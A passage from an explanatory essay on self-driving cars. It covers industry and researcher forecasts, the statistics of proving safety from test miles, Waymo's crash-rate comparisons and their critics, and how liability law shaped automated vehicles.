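which points to about 2049. The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends almost entirely on the first assumption. If the true requirement is ten times smaller, the date moves forward by about eight years. Perrone's own estimates of how much engineers can save with shortcuts in a limited area differ by a factor of 100, which is worth 17 years. A model this sensitive cannot do much better than an informed guess. His broader conclusion, that restricted sites will come long before all roads in all weather, fits the record so far, though it hardly needs the model.

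### What machine-learning researchers expected

Surveys of researchers offer a useful comparison because most respondents are not selling cars. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted 2,652 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. Of the 524 who responded, mostly in September and October 2019, 296 gave usable forecasts.

One survey question was about when an autonomous vehicle would drive more safely and efficiently than the median human "across a wide range of driving conditions". Only 41 people answered it, because each respondent saw only a few of the survey's milestones. The question was put to them in two ways.

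| Wording | Respondents | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance reach 10, 50 and 90 percent? | 18 | 5, 10 and 20 years |
| How likely is it within 1, 5 and 10 years? | 23 | 1, 20 and 70 percent |

The typical respondent therefore thought the milestone had about a one-in-five chance of arriving by late 2024 and at least an even chance by late 2029. One group put the chance at the ten-year mark at 50 percent and the other at 70 percent, but with samples this small, the gap could come from the wording or from who happened to get which version. Individuals disagreed far more. In the group of 18, their estimates of the time until an even chance ranged from zero to 50 years.

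It is too early to score the survey, and scoring it will not be easy because the question does not specify how many kinds of road and weather count as a wide range. A car might drive better than the median human in Phoenix but not in a snowstorm. The milestone also concerns ability, so a car could reach it even if nobody offers that car to the public.

These researchers were much more cautious than the executives. In 2015 and 2016, executives announced full autonomy within three to five years, with few visible doubts. In 2019, the researchers gave a comparable milestone a 20 percent chance of being reached within five years. Some of the difference is probably due to timing, because several company deadlines had passed by late 2019.

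### Error, loose wording and motive

Some of the apparent error comes only from loose wording. Nextgov's *A Timeline of When Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* (2017) listed companies' dates alongside what each company meant by "autonomous". Toyota and Nissan both gave 2020, but Toyota meant getting on and off the highway and changing lanes without the driver's input, while Nissan meant crossing city intersections in heavy traffic. Headline writers could easily treat the two promises as one.

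Summaries made the promises harder to interpret. For a workshop, Milakis (2014), in *Automobiles*, listed six carmakers, including General Motors and Nissan, that expected by 2020 to sell vehicles that drive themselves "at least part of the time". On a generous reading, ordinary driver assistance meets that description, yet Nissan had announced a fully autonomous car for the same year. Summaries also tended to leave out speakers' qualifications. In 2015, Fields of Ford said that fully autonomous cars would be on the market within five years, but he was reluctant to say that any of them would be Fords.

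Loose wording doesn't explain the specific promises, though, because nobody could read a promise of a car without pedals, or of a million robotaxis, as driver assistance. Those forecasts were either sincere but wrong or partly advertising.

The money that companies spent suggests that many were sincere. Ford put $1 billion into the startup Argo AI in 2017, according to Emerj. General Motors had spent billions on Cruise by the time *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Hiltzik, 2024) described General Motors as increasingly disenchanted. Companies rarely spend that much on something they expect to fail, although they may if they fear being left behind by a successful rival. Cruise also seems to have set its schedule honestly and then missed it. In 2019 its chief executive, Dan Ammann, said publicly that the company would not launch a driverless service in San Francisco that year because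 it needed many more miles of testing.

People inside the projects could easily overestimate how close they were. The Waymo employee who arranged Mahan's 2015 ride wrote a year later that he had been confident the car could handle "even the most challenging situations". He had watched the technology improve for years, but he was also writing on a company blog, so his statement may have been both sincere and promotional. Forecasters with no vehicles to sell, such as the US Secretary of Transportation in 2015, made similar mistakes, so a commercial motive was not necessary to be overconfident.

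Nearly all the company forecasts were too early. This is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the errors were independent, when honest mistakes should also produce some dates that are too late. The forecasters had seen the same demonstrations and read one another's announcements. Eight of the 26 forecasts on Driverless Future's page are for 2020, and those eight were made between January 2013 and January 2017. Separate engineering estimates made over four years would be unlikely to agree so well on a round number. It is more likely that companies imitated one another, which they may have done because they believed their rivals or because they did not want to look slow.

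Carmakers were under pressure not to look slow. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* noted that when Ford announced its vehicle for 2021, BMW had already promised one for the same year. Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, said that five years earlier, people would have called a carmaker's chief executive "crazy or nuts" for announcing mass production of fully autonomous vehicles.

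The case for a commercial motive is strongest at Tesla, because each new date helped to sell its self-driving software. Brooks writes that many buyers paid for the software expecting their own cars to soon earn money as taxis. Several other companies withdrew or postponed their forecasts after missing them, while Musk kept setting new dates a year or two ahead. This does not prove that he disbelieved them. Internal schedules from the same months would be better evidence, because they would show whether Tesla's engineers were working to the dates he announced.

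## Rare events and the miles needed to prove safety

Around 2013 or 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project arranged a drive around Palo Alto for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the drive was perfect and he had thought the technology was very close. The public could not ride in a driverless taxi until 2020.

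Suppose the drive lasted half an hour and covered 15 miles. If a car fails at random, F times per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without failing is e^(−Fn). Even a bad car will sometimes have a clean run, so the usual approach is to rule out only those failure rates that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that survives:

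F = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

For 15 miles, this upper bound is 3/15, or one failure every five miles. Karpathy's drive was good evidence that the car did not fail as often as every two miles, but it could not rule out a failure every ten. Google's car was better than the bound, since the company's cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes by 2010, but a passenger could not have learned that from the drive.

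The rule also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later and that nobody changes the car in the meantime. Repeated drives on dry afternoons in Palo Alto provide no evidence about how the car handles snow.

### From crashes to deaths

American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles. A car would need to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it crashes no more often than they do. That is about 105,000 drives like Karpathy's, which would take one car six years of nonstop driving.

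Deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated the miles needed for three increasingly difficult tests. The times in the table assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which was generous because Google's whole fleet then had 55 cars.

| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
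|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than people's, after a faultless run | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than people's | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

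A test that allows no deaths requires the fewest miles, but even a safe car can easily fail it. A car as safe as the average driver would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe would still fail about three times in four.

The bottom row allows for some deaths, and it requires far more miles because a 20 percent difference is easy to mistake for chance. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and cars that are 20 percent safer would cause about 99. A count of 99 typically varies by about ten in either direction by chance, so the gap of 25 is just large enough to detect reliably. Driving that far would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With five billion miles the chance falls to 50 percent, and detecting an improvement of only 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

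Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before they put cars on sale. They recommended simulation, tests of specific scenarios, and pilot services with rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. Their conclusion about deaths still looks right. For injuries and crashes, developers would need fewer miles than the table suggests if the cars turned out to be much safer than people, because a large difference is easier to detect. About eight million miles would probably be enough to detect an 80 percent reduction from the national injury rate.

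### Edge cases and the "march of nines"

Developers also use test miles to find and fix faults. The early fixes help most because they remove the most common problems. Many edge cases remain that are individually rare but together still happen often.

If the second most common kind of problem is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on, then fixing the first kind would remove 61 percent of all failures. Fixing the tenth might take just as much work and would remove only 0.6 percent.

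An edge case for an automated car can be routine for a person. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, says in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that this is true of about 95 percent of disengagements and accidents. Zipper's examples include cars that drove into flood water or through an active crime scene where police had drawn their guns. Nearly all human drivers would know to stay out of both, though few have practiced for either.

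Karpathy describes progress on such problems as "a march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the remaining failures to a tenth. In his experience, every nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated, without much confidence, that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years.

Whether the work stays constant depends on how quickly problems become rarer from one kind to the next. The table counts the fixes needed under two made-up patterns, assuming engineers fix the most common kinds first.

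| Failures remaining | Fixes needed if each kind is 10 percent rarer than the one before | Fixes needed if the nth kind is 1/n² as common as the first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 | 6 |
| 1 percent | 44 | 61 |
| 0.1 percent | 66 | 608 |
| 0.01 percent | 88 | 6,079 |

Under the first pattern, each nine takes 22 fixes, which is consistent with Karpathy's claim. Under the second, each nine takes about ten times as many fixes as the one before. City traffic could resemble either pattern. A good fix may also cover many kinds of problem, in which case the later nines would take fewer fixes than the second pattern implies.

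The effort needed to find the problems is harder to hold constant. A situation that arises once every ten million miles would come up about once a year in all of California's public-road testing. For the next nine, engineers would have to find situations ten times rarer. Equal effort per nine is therefore plausible mainly for a company whose fleet or simulator keeps growing.

Even so, Karpathy's rule explains the delay after his ride reasonably well. Going from one failure every five miles to one every 526,000 is an improvement by a factor of about 105,000, or five nines. At two or three nines every five years, that takes between 8 and 13 years, so a car starting in 2013 or 2014 would get there between 2021 and 2027. This is a rough check, since it assumes the worst failure rate consistent with the ride and bases the pace on recollections of another company's progress. But it shows how someone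 could see a perfect drive a decade before a product was ready, even with steady progress throughout.

Karpathy thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures do serious harm. He includes some software, because one mistake in production code can expose millions of people's personal data. He now says he is "very unimpressed by demos", especially those prepared for him. He thinks a little better of demonstrations he can interact with, presumably because he can then choose some of the tests.

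### Why disengagement reports cannot settle it

The claim about nines is hard to test with California's disengagement reports. If every nine took the same work and a company's effort stayed constant, the average distance between disengagements should grow tenfold at regular intervals. But the reports include only miles and takeovers, not engineering hours or spending, so they cannot show how much work or money each nine took. The distances are also an unreliable measure of progress.

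Suppose a test car needs a takeover every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and every 1,000 miles downtown. If it does 95 percent of its driving in the suburbs, it will average about 10,000 miles between takeovers. If the company then decides the car is ready for harder streets and does 95 percent of its testing downtown, the average falls to about 1,050. The car appears about a tenth as reliable, although its software is the same. A company that wanted a better average could get one by moving its testing from downtown to the suburbs.

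Starting a driverless service can also distort a company's figures. The reports cover only testing, so they may no longer include the company's most reliable driving. The remaining tests may involve new software, new vehicles or unfamiliar cities.

Takeovers also vary in seriousness, and some reflect only the safety driver's caution. According to Kalra and Paddock, developers can analyze a takeover afterward to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. Counting only the takeovers that prevented a crash is much more useful than counting them all, but the result depends on the developer's own model of what would have happened. Crashes of driverless cars are better evidence, once the cars have driven enough miles to estimate a crash rate.

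### What the driverless miles show

In 2016, automated cars had not yet driven enough miles to prove they were safe. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million automated miles since 2009, nearly always with a safety driver, and had been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Blanco and colleagues, cited by Kalra and Paddock, found that the cars might have fewer minor crashes than people, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths.

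Waymo had even less driverless evidence when it opened its service to the public. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo drove only 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020. Even if there had been no failures in those miles, the rule of three would have excluded only failure rates above one in 25,000 miles. Waymo therefore could not have shown that the service was safe from driverless mileage alone. It says it decides whether software is ready through a safety case that draws on road tests, simulation and other evidence. Statistical proof came after deployment, much as Kalra and Paddock had suggested it would have to.

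In 2024 Waymo drove 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix alone, and by June 2026 its total across five metropolitan areas had reached 271.3 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers, comparing its first 7.1 million miles with human driving, found 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Their latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

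Waymo updates the comparison on its website with the same methods. These are its figures through June 2026, for all cities together.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |

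The 95 percent reduction is based on about three Waymo crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time. Adding two such crashes would lower the reduction to about 91 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain but the reduction is still large.

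The human crash rates need more scrutiny than Waymo's, because people do not report every crash. To estimate the human rates, Waymo starts with police records from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. The federal road safety agency estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. It then weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

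These choices greatly affect the reported reduction in crashes. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is fairly similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But its reported reduction relative to human drivers is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

### An outside comparison

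The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with the crash reports that companies must send to federal regulators, which include incidents no ordinary driver would report, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a parking lot. They removed duplicates and any incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or involved no real crash, which left 736 crashes.

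Three reviewers read the description of each crash and asked whether "a reasonable person" would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the side of the car. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. They judged that only 22 percent of the crashes would have been reported.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers would have had about 200 over that distance. The method depends on judgment, but only badly wrong judgments would reverse the result. If the researchers had missed as many reportable crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 36 percent lower.

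IIHS found an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Its results varied by city. The rate for all reportable crashes was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher.

The San Francisco figure is far from Waymo's 90 percent, partly because Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes. The weighting probably also contributes, because IIHS used a human crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars concentrate on its busier streets. Some adjustment for this seems fair, but it makes the estimated benefit in San Francisco depend partly on a statistical model.

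Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often. This difference makes sense, because careful driving does more to prevent hitting the car ahead than being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and attributes many of them to serious mistakes by other drivers. When Waymo's car contributed to a crash, it was nearly always by being too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

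Nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore include every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers.

### What the critics dispute

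Several researchers told Zipper that they were not convinced. Liu wanted raw data and controlled experiments, and objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo and IIHS both excluded freeways from their figures for human drivers, which answers much of this objection for the streets they studied. But their results cannot show how safe the cars are on freeways, where Waymo says its mileage is still limited.

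Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Having nobody inside to hurt probably lowers the injury figures somewhat, but it cannot explain most of the reduction. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Its airbags also open whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as injury crashes.

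The average human driver is also a fairly low bar, since the average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a local crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. This suggests that newer vehicles explain very little of its advantage.

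Zipper's broader objection is that convenient robotaxis could increase total driving, and therefore deaths, even if each mile is safer. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel the benefit, but this is the wrong test. If a Waymo mile has 18 percent of the injury crashes of a human-driven mile, the service reduces injury crashes as long as more than 18 percent of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. That seems likely for a taxi service, although trips by passengers who would otherwise have taken a train don't count as replacing human driving.

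Strong evidence shows that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Two different methods produced nearly the same figure, and none of these objections is large enough to explain a gap of about 80 percent.

### Whether anyone can judge the death rate yet

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but the test allows no deaths over that distance. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

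Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated from these figures that Waymo had a higher death rate per mile than American drivers, who average about one death per 80 million miles. The arithmetic is correct, but two events are far too few to support a conclusion. They are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, or from more than four times the American average to less than a sixth of it.

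The comparison also mixes crashes per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. National statistics would show one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. If only one of the cars belonged to a robotaxi fleet, the fleet's record would show one crash in 100 miles, and the fleet would look twice as dangerous as human drivers who crash equally often. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so this error can be large.

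Waymo agrees that it does not have enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. The number it needs depends on its cars' death rate. If that rate is 80 percent below the national one, in line with the injury results, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing an improvement with 95 percent confidence. If it is only 50 percent below, Waymo would need about 1.8 billion miles. Koopman estimates that it needs around two billion.

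Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Waymo averaged about 12 million driverless miles a month. At that pace it would reach 580 million miles in the middle of 2028 and 1.8 billion around 2036, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. The national death rate is a stand-in for a local benchmark, because it includes rural highways where Waymo does not operate. Using a local benchmark could make these dates earlier or later.

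Until then, serious injuries are the best available guide. Serious and fatal crashes have many of the same causes, such as speed and alcohol, so a car that avoids 95 percent of serious crashes probably avoids many fatal ones. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo built both the software and the simulation.

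Software updates make safety harder to prove. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a faulty update might have been responsible. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since miles driven on the old software may not show how safe the new software is. Suppose each version drives 40 million miles before it is replaced. Human drivers would have about 150 injury crashes over that distance, but fewer than one death. Under Koopman's rule, Waymo could compare each version's injury rate with that of human drivers, but it would never have enough miles on one version to measure its death rate.

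## Who pays when an automated car crashes

An automated car with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers still hurts some people, and someone has to compensate them. After an ordinary crash, a driver's insurer usually pays. When nobody was driving, the company that built the car tends to pay instead. For decades, lawyers and engineers worried that this liability would keep safer cars off the market.

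### From careless drivers to defective products

In most American states, drivers must compensate the people they injure through negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 a federal judge, Learned Hand, put the idea as a formula. Someone who skips a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Kalra, Anderson and Wachs (2009), in *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, a RAND study, give the example of a driver who puts off fixing his brakes. If he has a 50 percent chance of causing a $10,000 injury, he is negligent unless the repair would cost more than $5,000.

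Insurance adjusters rarely do this calculation. They use rules of thumb, such as presuming that a driver who hits another car from behind is at fault, and they settle most claims without a lawsuit.

Suppose a commuter is reading email in a Level 3 car when it hits the car ahead. She would be at fault under the rule of thumb for rear-end crashes, but she was using the system as its maker intended. The victim may have no negligent driver to sue and would have to rely on product liability law, which holds companies liable for defects in what they sell.

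A car has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its design, for example because a sensor was badly fitted. It can also be defective because its maker gave inadequate warnings. Most disputes over automation are likely to concern the design, which affects every car of that model. Some courts ask whether the car was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many others weigh the design's risks against its benefits and ask whether a safer alternative was feasible.

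Lawsuits against the maker of an automated car cost more and take longer than ordinary crash claims. They also become harder for the maker to defend against as automation increases. At Level 2, the maker can argue that the driver was at least partly to blame, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road. The maker can't make that argument at Level 4, because there is no driver.

### Why a safer car can cost its maker more

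The maker of an automated car pays for the crashes the car causes, but nobody pays the maker for the crashes it prevents. This table gives invented figures for 100,000 cars over one year, on the assumption that automation halves the number of injury crashes.

| | Ordinary cars | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 1,000 | 500 |
| Total cost, at $50,000 a crash | $50 million | $25 million |
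| Share the maker pays | 2 percent | 80 percent |
| Maker's bill | $1 million | $20 million |
| Bill for drivers and their insurers | $49 million | $5 million |

The total cost falls by $25 million, but the maker pays 20 times as much, so a company that considered only its own legal costs would not sell the safer car.

But the maker could raise the price. Its extra cost is $190 per car per year, while drivers save $440 in insurance claims, so a buyer who paid the extra $190 would still be $250 ahead. Ayers (1994) used this reasoning in *Tort Reform and "Smart" Highways*, a report for Virginia's transportation research council, to argue that a shift in liability does not by itself justify government help. Crashes are a real cost of driving, and drivers would still pay for them through the price of the car.

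Ayers thought the argument was flawed because people underestimate their risk of serious injury. Fewer than 60 percent of Virginians wore seat belts at the time, although buckling one takes seconds. People like this may refuse to pay more for a safer car even when it is worth the money. Insurers also need claims data before they can confidently cut premiums, so the first buyers would pay the higher price before they saw much of the saving.

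The price increase also fails if claims against a company cost much more than claims against a driver. In the example, if lawyers' fees and larger awards made each claim against the maker 2.25 times as expensive as one against a driver, the maker's extra cost would equal the drivers' whole saving. If each claim were three times as expensive, the maker would have to charge $590 a year for a car that saved its owner $440.

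### Fears in the 1990s

Ayers expected little liability trouble from traffic signals and route information, but a great deal from automated highways. Like airline passengers, people riding on them would have no responsibility for a crash. Even "phenomenal safety improvements" would probably not keep manufacturers and highway departments from paying more for crashes than they already did. He thought this could delay or prevent automated highways.

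Virginia had already faced this problem on a foggy mountain stretch of Interstate 64, where it had set airport runway lights into the pavement though it was not obliged to. One section of the lights failed, and two people died and 44 were injured in a 54-vehicle pileup. State officials expected lawsuits over the broken lights, though they would have faced none if the state had never installed them.

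For equipment inside cars, Ayers favored liability disclaimers and federal safety rules that would shield companies that complied. For automated highways, he suggested legal limits on damages or a federal promise to cover part of them, as Congress had arranged for nuclear power. But he also made a good case for waiting, because nobody knew how large the liability would be, and uninterested consumers might have judged correctly that the technology was not worth the price.

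Kalra and colleagues describe interviews from 1993 in which carmakers told the legal scholar Kent Syverud that fear of liability had already hurt research at several companies. The interviews are useful evidence because a canceled project leaves no court record. But the carmakers stood to gain from legal protection, so they had a reason to stress the danger.

In February 1997, six months before the San Diego demonstration, the National Automated Highway System Consortium co-sponsored a two-day workshop on liability in Washington. Its *Joint Workshop on Liability Issues in Advanced Vehicle Control* (1997) records that no major group there expected liability to stop the technology. Every group except the manufacturers thought competition within industries was a bigger obstacle to new products than liability. Stephen Roberts, a lawyer, called the liability threat to automated highways a "mantra"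 that the press repeated without support from the case law. One discussion group concluded that the problem was fear of liability rather than the actual risk.

A group that reported through a General Motors engineer was more worried. It pointed out that once drivers became passengers, companies would lose two of their main defenses, both of which depend on the driver having been careless, so it thought automated highways might open abroad first. Houston's transit agency described two deaths soon after it opened a carpool lane, when someone entered in the wrong direction. The resulting judgments were the largest ever against the agency, and the trial focused on safety equipment that it had planned but not yet installed. A company or agency could therefore be sued for introducing a safety system too slowly as well as for introducing a faulty one.

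The meeting's optimism is somewhat less credible because the consortium's job included promoting automated highways. Cheon adds that liability could make a system less useful without stopping it. A highway department trying to minimize its legal risk might run the lanes so cautiously that they carried fewer cars and relieved less congestion.

### RAND's proposed remedies

By 2009 the liability question was about automated cars rather than automated lanes. Kalra and colleagues did not expect liability to deter drivers or their insurers, who would gain from fewer crashes. They were more concerned about manufacturers. They imagined an automatic brake that prevents 80 percent of one kind of crash and does nothing in the rest. Victims of the remaining 20 percent could argue that the brake was defective, so a company might decide not to sell it, even though it would make nobody worse off.

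Air bags are a real example of the same imbalance. Federal regulators calculated that air bags saved 8,369 lives between 1987 and 2001 and killed 291 people between 1990 and mid-2008. The families of the 291 could sue, but most of the survivors would never know that an air bag had saved them.

One remedy in the RAND study is for courts to count the crashes a technology prevents when they decide whether its design is defective. This would protect the maker of the automatic brake, but it could also protect a company that made too little effort to improve its design. Suppose a company can sell a system that prevents 70 percent of crashes or, for slightly more, one that prevents 90 percent. The company could sell the worse system and still win in court if it gets credit for every crash that system prevents. But if the court considers only the crash that led to the lawsuit, the company might sell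 neither system.

The other main remedy is federal preemption, in which a national safety standard overrides conflicting state law and blocks some lawsuits. In 2000 the Supreme Court used this principle to reject a claim against Honda for leaving out an air bag, because federal rules had deliberately let carmakers phase air bags in. Preemption would give companies one set of rules instead of 51, but it relies on a single agency to set the right standard, and it can leave injured people without legal recourse. Kalra and colleagues suggested that Congress consider preemption only as part of a comprehensive system of regulation.

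They also thought some delay might be appropriate for fully driverless cars, whose reliability was hard to prove. A company that won't pay for crashes its own software causes may know that the software isn't good enough.

### Two crashes with a person at the wheel

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The board blamed the driver's inattention and criticized Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and assessing the risks inadequately.

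Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car therefore did not settle who is responsible when nobody is driving, because the court could still hold a driver responsible.

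Tesla's largest defeat in court also involved a driver who was supposed to be watching the road. In April 2019 a Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, ran through a stop sign in Florida at about 62 miles per hour while its driver reached for his phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Tesla owed about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

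The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla took the case to a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had failed in committee in March.

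The verdict is weak evidence that courts punish companies for making driving safer. Much of the legal trouble over Autopilot concerns what Tesla led drivers to believe. In 2009 Kalra and colleagues imagined a carmaker that advertised "autopilot-like" features, a customer who fell asleep while using them, and a lawsuit for misrepresentation. In a California case over a fatal crash with a fire truck, the judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported in September that Tesla had settled that case confidentially before trial. Juries do not always side with the victims. In 2023 Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes.

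Tesla is large enough to afford the sums awarded so far. The Florida award is about a quarter of 1 percent of its 2024 revenue. IT之家 estimates that all pending claims total up to $14.5 billion, or about 15 percent of that revenue, but plaintiffs rarely receive everything they ask for. A startup would find even the Florida award harder to pay.

### Companies that agreed to pay

Some companies tried to end the uncertainty by offering to accept liability themselves. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Volvo had no such car on sale, so the promise cost it nothing at the time. Mercedes went further in 2022, saying it would take responsibility for crashes that its Drive Pilot system caused while engaged, as long as the driver met duties such as taking over when asked.

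Drive Pilot worked only in slow highway traffic, which also limited what Mercedes might have to pay, because such traffic involves few pedestrians and its crashes are less likely to kill. Mercedes withdrew the system without having faced any well-known lawsuit over a crash. But if fear of liability helped to keep eyes-off systems so restricted, it may have contributed indirectly to the weak demand for them.

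The economics are better for robotaxis. A taxi company that employs drivers already pays when they are negligent. If it replaces them with software that crashes less, it keeps the saving. With the invented figures above, the bill for a company that owned all 100,000 cars would fall from as much as $50 million to $25 million. The company would not need to persuade a buyer to pay for safety or wait for an insurer to lower a premium.

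Waymo's record suggests that the saving is real. In the Swiss Re study, its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, so the average claim would have to cost more than 12 times as much to cancel the saving. California requires operators to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The operator of a large fleet can sensibly cover routine claims itself, because their yearly total is fairly predictable, and buy insurance for rare, very large ones.

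Even a serious crash has been affordable for a company developing automated cars. In October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Her settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million, while General Motors had spent billions on Cruise. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more than the settlement did.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed company responsible for how an approved car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offenses such as dangerous driving that occur while the system is in control. This immunity would not have protected the Tempe safety driver, whose job was to supervise an unapproved test car. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer,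 so victims do not have to prove a defect in the software.

### How much difference liability made

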